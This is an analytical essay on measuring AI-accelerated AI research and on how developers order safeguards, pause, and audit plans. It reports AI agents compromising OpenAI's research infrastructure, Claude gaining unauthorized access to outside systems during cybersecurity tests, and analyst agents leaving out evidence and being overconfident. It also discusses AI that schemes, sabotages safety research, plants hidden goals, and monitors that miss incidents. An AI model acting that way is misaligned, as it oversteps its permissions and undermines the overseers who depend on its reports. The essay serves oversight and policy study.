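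Counting output is a poor substitute for asking people. Kwa, of METR, has modeled what the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers ship implies about researchers' speed, though some colleagues there disagree. The implied speedup depends heavily on bottlenecks. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would mean that the other work has also become faster, or that engineers now write code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort.

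### The trend in overall capability

Anthropic also tracks a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic plots each model's score against its date and checks whether the line has become steeper. The index can stay useful longer than any single test because developers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

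A developer needs scores from several models to distinguish a faster trend from a single large jump. Suppose an index normally rises one point a month and any model's score may be off by three points. If the pace doubles, new models' scores will take more than three months to rise clearly above the old trend, and the first model to do so might just be unusually good. After six months the evidence would be much clearer, but by then the developer would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

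In April, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had improved by more than the earlier trend predicted. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI speeding up research and concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model," that the model had not crossed the threshold. In June it judged Mythos 5 to be on trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders who see only public releases may therefore recognize an acceleration later than the developer does.

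Even a clear acceleration may come from a better training method that people invented rather than from automation. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure and explain the acceleration. Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined the scores of released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to on tasks with clear goals. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of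 the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is very uncertain. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

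Anthropic had been less certain than its public statement in August suggested. According to Brinsa, the private version of its risk report put the speedup just below two and said it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it can change what a company says about a threshold set at exactly two.

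Based on METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion depends on how one reads the test, part of which compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and the current pace would be only about 1.6 times that. Anthropic avoided this question in its own declaration by relying on expected progress.

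### What a doubling requires

The arithmetic suggests that researchers must be working many times faster before the pace of AI progress doubles. Forecasters often measure that progress in effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold.

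In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, with computing power and better algorithms each contributing a factor of three. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

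Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work does not speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra's simple model gives equal weight to researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the speedup in labor. The same researchers would then have to do nine times as much work to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

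The table applies her model to Anthropic's example.

| Pace of overall progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth needed from algorithms | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Speedup in researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 times | 3 times | None | None |
| 1.5 times normal | 27 times | 9 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 times normal | 81 times | 27 times | 3 times | 9 times |
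| 5 times normal | 59,049 times | 19,683 times | 9 times | 81 times |

Cotra estimates that the labor speedup at Anthropic is now about tenfold, since each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speedup staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her model magnifies any uncertainty about overall progress. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for overall progress corresponds to a labor speedup of about 1.4 to 23.

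If the model is roughly right, researchers' speed would give an earlier warning than overall progress. A developer's researchers could be working four times as fast as usual while its models were improving only 1.5 times as fast. But the only direct measures of researchers' speed are the surveys that METR found unconvincing, so developers have a good reason to improve them.

### Thresholds that may come too late

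OpenAI's late sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold is AI progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Six months at that pace would produce two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* rounds this up to about three years and calls the threshold too permissive. Even the exact figure is a low estimate, because it assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold. A gradual rise would add more progress before the six months began.

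The same critique argues that nobody could apply the test as written. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one with another, and "several months" could mean three or nine. OpenAI also names no test for the early sign, a superhuman research scientist. The critique argues that even this sign would come too late to act on, because by then a model could already do AI research better than the best people.

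There is still a case for high thresholds. A halt is expensive, and OpenAI's would also stop the development of models intended for safety purposes. A company that halts because of a false alarm may be slower to halt the next time, or may rewrite the rule. High thresholds are also easier to measure reliably. Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company with a threshold of 1.5 could choose a method of analysis that put it on either side. A fivefold speedup is well above that range.

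Crossing a threshold is not always an emergency. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold but still rated the risk of catastrophe from them as low.

These are good reasons not to halt at the first sign of acceleration, but they don't justify waiting for a fivefold speedup before preparing. A developer could use a low threshold to trigger preparation and a high one to trigger a halt. A false alarm at the low threshold would do much less harm than an unnecessary halt, because the company would only have built some safeguards early. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds in this way, but places them only slightly below its critical levels, which may not leave much time to prepare.

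The critique proposes an earlier trigger based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Developers would halt when the time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. The critique describes the exact figure as somewhat arbitrary and expresses the hope that it would leave about two years to prepare.

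Newer results leave less time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In November 2026, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Two months of full-time work is about 333 hours, a little over twelve times as long. If the doubling rate held, models would reach a 333-hour horizon in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. That is a few months before OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

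Time horizons depend mostly on tasks that a computer can score, so they may be a poor measure of how well models do research that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new ways to evaluate AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon could therefore overstate how close AI is to replacing researchers. The gap is also bad for safety planning because designing evaluations and judging arguments are safety work, and models seem to be worse at them than at the coding that speeds up capability research.

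Pretraining loss might give an even earlier signal. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before it becomes a finished product. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses for several years of its models, measured on its own code. From these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have predicted a slowdown. This doesn't mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast, because nobody knows exactly how much ability a given drop in loss brings. The figures also don't show how much of the change is due to automated research.

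Whether these warnings come in time depends on how long the safeguards take to build. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices would take more than two years. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a developer that wanted its safeguards ready by the time models reached a two-month horizon would have had to start when the horizon was a little over three hours. Counting back from 27 hours at the same rate puts that point around the end of 2025.

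## In what order could capabilities and safeguards be built?

People who propose an order usually specify which safeguards should come before which capabilities, but they don't always say what a developer should do if the capability comes first. OpenAI was in roughly that position in the summer of 2026, and its records show where the computing power went when part of its research stopped.

### Four safeguards and two thresholds

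Clymer and colleagues wrote their list after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. The list sets two thresholds and names two safeguards that should be in place before each is reached.

At the first threshold, AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. A company has crossed it if giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, people at the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do the work. They should also be able to detect agents that badly misuse computing power, for instance by training a model nobody authorized. Both safeguards have to work even when agents try to get around them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

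At the second threshold, AI could improve itself or other AI until it was able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This improvement would take about a year or less, and would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should have security that stops well-resourced hackers, insiders and the AI itself from taking the software. They should also be telling their governments promptly about any catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates, even if the model is only used inside the company. Clymer and colleagues think this threshold may be higher than the first, and that AI may never cross it.

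It makes sense for safeguards against sabotage to come before security against theft, because agents can sabotage research as soon as they do most of it, while theft becomes most dangerous once a stolen model can improve itself. But the security takes years of work, so a developer has to start on it long before the first of these thresholds.

Anthropic has probably crossed the first threshold already. If AI doubles a team's productivity, giving it up would reduce output about as much as losing half the team. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about twelve times faster. Even if they overestimated the speedup several times over, the company would still be past the threshold. Yet its central records of AI development, which would help with both safeguards due by that threshold, are not due until January 2027.

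Clymer and colleagues do not tell a developer in this position to stop. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action," and no one is required to follow the list.

### A new safety case at each rise in capability

A developer could make its models somewhat more capable, write a safety case, and continue only if the case is sound. METR's template requires this at a single threshold. Repeating it after every substantial rise in capability would make the plan depend less on having set that threshold correctly.

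Somebody has to decide how large a rise calls for a new case. In October 2024 Anthropic set its full assessments to occur after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements made after a model's initial training had accumulated. In the company's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, it would take less than four months. A calendar-only trigger would work less well, because six months would cover a threefold rise at the normal pace but a ninefold rise at the doubled pace.

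The rule would also limit how fast capabilities could advance. Suppose a safety case takes three months to write and check. At double the normal pace, the developer would have about three weeks to spare between cases. At five times the normal pace, a fourfold rise would take only six weeks, so capability researchers would have to wait for the safety researchers. This limit would apply without anyone having to predict how hard the safety work would be.

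Anthropic's current policy contains a weaker version of this requirement. The company promises to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, so the model may have been in use for weeks by then.

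Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. But it admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that developers would ideally wait for something like a safety case before each advance, but that they are unlikely to have enough time.

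### Reserving AI labor, or restricting it

A developer could also reserve part of its AI labor for safety, much as OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. But it is hard to know how much to reserve. Redwood Research suggests that once AI does nearly all the research, keeping each new generation safe might take negligible effort, or ten times as much effort as making it more capable. Reserving a fifth of the labor would give safety a quarter as much as capabilities, while the ten-times case would require reserving about 91%.

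Redwood Research expects the burden to lighten as AI labor becomes plentiful, because safety work benefits more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capability work does.

A reserved share stays the same even if the safety researchers find that the problem is twice as hard as they thought, and the other four-fifths of the company carries on as before. The developer would need a second rule, such as raising the share or stopping capability work when safety work misses its targets.

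Another option is to let AI do only research that people or programs can check. Redwood Research describes a gradual version, in which people rely on AI for some tasks while supervising it closely on others or doing those themselves. For example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until AI has shown it is good at them.

This restriction might not rule out much useful work at first. In an experiment that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes in *Import AI 467*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded its answers and rejected both. The agent had solved the engineering problems, but it settled on a few approaches early and had trouble giving up unpromising ones. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result suggests that an agent of this kind is most useful for the well-defined work it would still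 be allowed to do.

The larger problem is that the restriction would affect safety research more than capability research, because computers can score a larger share of capability research. A developer that allowed all checkable work would automate much of its capability research and leave the hardest safety research to people. To avoid this, it would also have to restrict the subject of the research.

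### The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of what its authors think should happen. In Plan A, the course they prefer, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They wrote the accompanying alignment roadmap for Plan C, a worse situation with much less time. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and has to decide how to use that lead.

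| Phase | What the company does | What must be true before the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Develops safety methods while AI is too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research | AI more than triples the effective labor in AI research, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job |
| Mitigation | Makes AI more capable, and uses it for safety research under controls that assume it may be scheming | AI is capable enough to automate both AI research and ongoing safety research |
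| Pause | Stops raising general ability and spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work | The AI is aligned and competent enough to take over, and some of the lead remains |
| After the handoff | Leaves AI to build and align its successors, handle outside threats and make strategic decisions | None |

The company pauses in the third phase because by then AI can do a great deal of safety research, and because the authors think controls can keep the risk fairly low until then. They would pause earlier if the controls stopped working or the company had a large lead. They would also consider an earlier pause if security were so poor that foreign rivals advanced mostly by copying the company, since slowing down would then slow the rivals too.

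During the second phase, the authors mainly worry that AI will plant hidden goals in its successors or sabotage safety research. They also expect safety research to speed up less than other AI research. In one of their estimates, the safety speedup is the general speedup raised to the power of 0.6, so when AI makes research labor 15 times as productive, safety labor would be only about five times as productive. To keep the ratio of 1 to 19 from the earlier example, a company would then need about 13% of its researchers on safety, up from 5%.

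This phase may also be short. In *The Checklist*, Bowman warned that the period in which AI merely helps with research could end abruptly in an intelligence explosion.

Redwood Research argues that people should hand over the work only to an AI that is not scheming and that accepts correction from the people or institution in charge of it. The AI must also be good at messy conceptual research that nobody can check, and wise enough to make its successors more trustworthy and competent than itself. A good enough AI would improve the next, so people would not need to build a perfect one. Redwood Research is fairly confident that a good enough AI is possible, but unsure how hard it is to build. It recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the task requires, since more capable AI is more likely to scheme.

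Redwood Research estimates that the first AI, if people prepare it well, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. Most of the difficulty is in preparing it well. The developer would have to test the AI for good judgment on questions where the developer cannot recognize a good answer. The developer could check whether the AI rediscovers unpublished research or can identify models deliberately trained to scheme. But *AI 2040* concedes that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very hard, and that this question needed more careful thought than it received.

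If the work takes longer than the company's lead lasts, the company has to choose between handing the research over to an AI it does not trust and falling behind. The authors consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. They expect real companies to do worse, by continuing past the pause point and gradually losing control of the research without ever deciding to hand it over.

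Plan A deals with the same problem by removing the deadline. Under a verified agreement, developers would pause when AI was about as capable as top human experts, and could extend the pause indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that something like this will happen.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's pause began on July 20, 2026, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or use tools with internet access.

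OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case. Some reinforcement learning continued on models of Astra's class, but until August 6 most of the computing power it used went to testing the new safeguards.

On August 7, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra could then run only in more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first. On August 18, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

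According to data OpenAI published, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after August 7. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of its computing power, the power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses." The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that a restriction had this result even at a company that wanted it to work. A company that resented the restriction would probably look harder for other uses.

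The data cover one week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. They don't show how much of the redirected computing power went to safety research, or how much the researchers learned from it. Experiments on weaker models may be less dangerous and less useful, so a restriction could reduce risk even if total computing use barely changed. OpenAI also says its new security requirements caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

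The episode still exposes a weakness in plans to stop capability work while safety work continues. If only one model is restricted, researchers can move to another and keep improving the algorithms that will make the next generation more capable. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit the total computing power available for capability research, or assign whatever the pause frees up to safety. About half of the computing power that Astra-class models had been using went to other models. A rule made in advance could have given all of that half to safety research.

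Anthropic's two-week wait after training a new model has a similar gap, because researchers can go on using older models for capability research.

A pause can also interrupt safety research. Studying Astra safely required the same secure environments as any other work on it, so OpenAI had to move its safety projects too, although it moved them first. A developer that wants safety research to continue during a pause needs to have those environments ready beforehand.

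### The argument from competition

The best reason for a developer not to wait for safeguards is that its competitors may not wait either. Suppose a careful developer is four months ahead of a careless one and needs a year to build a safeguard. If it pauses for that year, the careless developer catches up after four months and leads for the other eight. The pause delays the dangerous capability by four months, and the capability then comes from a company that takes fewer precautions. The careful developer no longer has a frontier model to study, so its safety research becomes less relevant to the most dangerous systems. Governments and other companies also have less reason to listen to it.

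Anthropic says it dropped its unconditional promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable because what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It argues that a pause by one developer can increase that total.

This argument is serious but applies only to the part of a pause that exceeds the developer's lead. In the example, the careful developer would still be ahead after a three-month pause. A two-week pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra in early September, although this is weak evidence of how far a year-long pause would set a developer back.

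Any developer can also use the argument, and most of them probably believe they are more careful than their rivals. If they all act on it, nobody pauses, even if everyone would prefer a general slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if both had cooperated.

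A developer that falls behind may keep some influence. One option in the *AI 2040* roadmap is for the leading company to stop, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever is ahead. Giving up the lead would also show governments and competitors that the company meant its warnings. *AI 2040* raises the concern that competitors might not use the research, but points out that a company has an interest in believing this. It also calls it doubtful that any chief executive would agree to the plan.

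### Commitments that depend on competitors

In its policy, Anthropic tries to keep the part of the old promise that the argument from competition doesn't undermine. The policy describes three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary. In the third, a competitor has adopted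 a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies when competition is most dangerous, in a close race with a careless competitor. If Anthropic is level with two competitors and one of them is careless, it doesn't have the clear lead that one promise requires, and its competitors aren't all careful, as the other requires. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it is hard for a company to know what its rivals have in their labs. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause in other situations, which Anthropic says it would strongly consider.

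A separate rule applies when Anthropic decides to go ahead because others are creating similar risks anyway. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and relies partly on this comparison, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the risk report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use this argument quietly, but do not forbid it.

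The first promise may soon matter. In November, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, based on models it expects to build. If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, whether it must delay depends on how close its competitors are.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Clark counted about 1,337 signers, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and co-founders and chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive,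 Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

The statement calls for developing the means of slowing down before any decision to use them. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, it does not ask for a stop or a pause. It also doesn't name a capability that should trigger one, and the signers' employers can carry on as before while governments develop the tools. But those tools would greatly weaken the argument from competition, because a developer that could verify that its rivals had slowed down would have less to lose by waiting.

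Fortune (2026) suggests that the signers may have worded the statement carefully because of the regulatory climate. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government can already hold back a finished model, but slowing research on new models in several countries at once would be much harder.

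Others want firmer limits. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signers called on all frontier developers to negotiate a shared framework for pacing that third parties could verify. They want developers to work together until safety progress has demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities, with the framework supplementing government action. Congressman Josh Gottheimer asked for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

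The strictest proposal is a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people had signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. The ban would not stop developers from automating research with weaker AI, so they could still use AI to look for the evidence needed to lift it.

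The idea of pausing when tests reveal danger is also older than the current frameworks. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers coordinate pauses based on such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### If safety work proves harder than hoped

The proposals differ most when safety research is slow. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level in one year at the current pace, but the safeguards will take three. The table shows what would happen if developers followed each proposal exactly.

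| Proposal | What must come before the next step | What happens if the safeguards take three years | Condition for stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues' safeguards | Understanding and oversight of agents, then security and disclosure to governments | The developer misses the goal and decides for itself what to do | No |
| A new safety case at each rise | A case that holds up | Development waits for up to two years | Yes |
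| Labor reserved for safety | Nothing, once the developer has set the share | Capability work continues without the safeguards | No |
| AI limited to checkable research | A way to check the results | AI does not take on the remaining safety work, but capability work can continue | Only for the work nobody can check |
| *AI 2040* roadmap (Plan C) | AI that people can trust to take over | The company pauses until it has used most of its lead, then takes a risk or falls behind | Yes, but the pause lasts only as long as the lead |
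| Plan A | Alignment good enough for AI beyond the level of top experts | The pause continues under the agreement | Yes |
| Anthropic's promise when it is ahead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic waits until a competitor comes close | Yes, but the delay lasts only as long as the lead |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing down | Governments may have a way to slow development, but no rule requires them to use it | No |
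| Ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | The ban continues | Yes, for superintelligence only |

A developer could combine several of these by reserving labor for safety, starting with checkable research, and requiring a new safety case before each rise in capability. The first two measures would get the safeguards ready sooner, and the third would hold back development if the safeguards were still late.

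The safety case is the only one of these three measures that requires a developer to stop when the safeguards are late, and competition puts the most pressure on it. A developer acting alone can wait without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasts, which in the example is probably much less than two years. It could wait longer only if it accepted being overtaken or if its rivals were waiting too.

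A rule for pausing development needs a rule for resuming it, or the developer can end the pause whenever it becomes expensive. The safety case provides one, because development resumes when the case holds up. In August OpenAI said it would establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding with its largest planned training run, but it did not specify in the announcement how much would be enough.

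## How could an outsider audit a plan for this problem?

An outsider can look for circular dependence in a plan by reading the developer's risk framework, safety plan and risk reports, most of which are public. The audit checks whether the plan's parts can be built in a workable order. It can't show that any safeguard works, because that takes evidence from inside the company.

### The procedure

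1. List the developer's safety claims, and restate each one so that it could turn out to be false. "We use AI to monitor AI" hardly can. "The monitor will alert staff to most sabotage within an hour" can.
2. Name the capability each claim assumes, and how much of it.
3. Match that capability to the thresholds in the developer's framework. "Unclear" is an acceptable entry.
4. List the safeguards the framework calls for at that threshold, keeping firm promises apart from goals and from recommendations to the industry.
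5. Ask who or what will produce and test each safeguard: people, ordinary software, AI below the threshold, or AI that has crossed it.
6. Mark a circular dependence wherever a required safeguard doesn't exist yet and only AI that has crossed the threshold could produce it. Make a separate note of any safeguard whose only evidence comes from the AI it is supposed to restrain.
7. Look for a stopping rule, which says what the developer must do if a safeguard is late, and for a fallback that needs no flagged capability.

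Step 5 is usually the hardest to complete from public documents, because frameworks tend to list safeguards without specifying who will build them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Her objection is strong against an audit that tries to certify a model as safe. It matters less for an audit of a plan, because an auditor can find a missing stopping rule without knowing how large the risk is, and can report a claim as a finding if it is too vague to restate in step 1.

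### A worked case: AI that reads Anthropic's development logs

Anthropic plans to have AI searching central records of its AI development by January 2027. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behavior, and training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution. The goal includes no detection rate or response time. An auditor might restate it as a claim that AI reading the logs will find most serious sabotage early enough for staff to limit the damage. Anthropic might object to that wording, but its objection would help clarify what it is claiming.

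As in amplified oversight, the capability a log reader needs depends on what it has to detect. Ordinary software can flag a login from an unexpected country, but spotting subtle faults in training data takes research skill. A plan that relies on a log reader also assumes that the reader is honest, which needs its own evidence.

The log reader doesn't have to replace Anthropic's research staff, so it could stay below the threshold for automated research. But relying on it brings the company closer to the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The safeguards Anthropic recommends for that threshold include monitoring what AI does inside the company. The log reader is itself a monitor, so the auditor has to find out who or what monitors it.

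The table covers step 5 and separates what an outsider can learn from public documents from what takes inside access.

| Part of the safeguard | Who or what could produce it | What public documents settle | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Engineers, probably with AI writing much of the code | The goal and its deadline | Which activities leave no record; whether a model can alter the logs |
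| Reading the logs | AI, with people reading samples | That AI will do it | Which model does it, and whether it also does the work it checks |
| Testing the reader | People who plant sabotage for it to find | That Anthropic evaluates its existing automated monitors | How much the new reader misses, and how many false alarms it raises |
| Evidence that the reader is honest | People and AI, through alignment assessments | The published results | Full transcripts and unpublished results |
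| Responding to alerts | Staff | Nothing in the goal itself | Who receives alerts, how fast they act and how often they dismiss one |

The goal is probably not circular by the definition in step 6, because models below the automated research threshold can already read logs in bulk, and people can test them with planted sabotage. But if Anthropic used the same model to do the research and read the logs, and judged its honesty mainly by the model's own reports, the auditor would have to note that the evidence came from the model being judged.

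Anthropic's recent experience suggests that a developer's search of its own records can also miss incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a further set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

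Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 380 working years to do the same review, so the plan depends heavily on AI.

An auditor can test a monitor by planting sabotage in the transcripts it checks, but this won't show whether other transcripts never reached it. An auditor with inside access should therefore also compare the logs with independent records, such as those of computing use, because every training run and test uses chips whether or not anyone logs it. Incomplete coverage is a realistic worry, since Mowshowitz's contents list for the August risk report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with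 access to sensitive resources.

On step 7, the goal has no stopping rule. If the logs aren't ready in time, Anthropic has to discuss the missed goal in a later risk report, but it doesn't have to slow down. Anthropic has a partial fallback. Simple software can search for web addresses, people can read samples, and the company already uses sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), reviews of code changes and security around model weights. These could prevent some sabotage without a capable log reader, but they would be much less useful for spotting subtle faults in training data.

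An outside auditor may end up relying on AI too. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR who studied the attack on Hugging Face had to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million stored records. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agents they used to analyze them repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Auditors should apply step 5 to their own work, and they need a way to tell whether a company has given them everything.

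### When Anthropic's policy requires outside review

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's automated research threshold. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report.

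The first condition is the weak point. The review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, and that decision is one of the judgments an outsider would most want to check.

The August 2026 report did not trigger the rule, because Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The Trust could still have requested a review but did not, so Anthropic was free to publish without a formal one. METR's reviews of two of the report's sections came out in October and November. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not use its power to request a review, and he wants it to do so next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts external review first among three things that would settle doubts about the report.

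The next report is due by February 2027. Anthropic's November filing doesn't settle whether that report will need a review, because the filing was about expected models and the rule applies to models the report covers.

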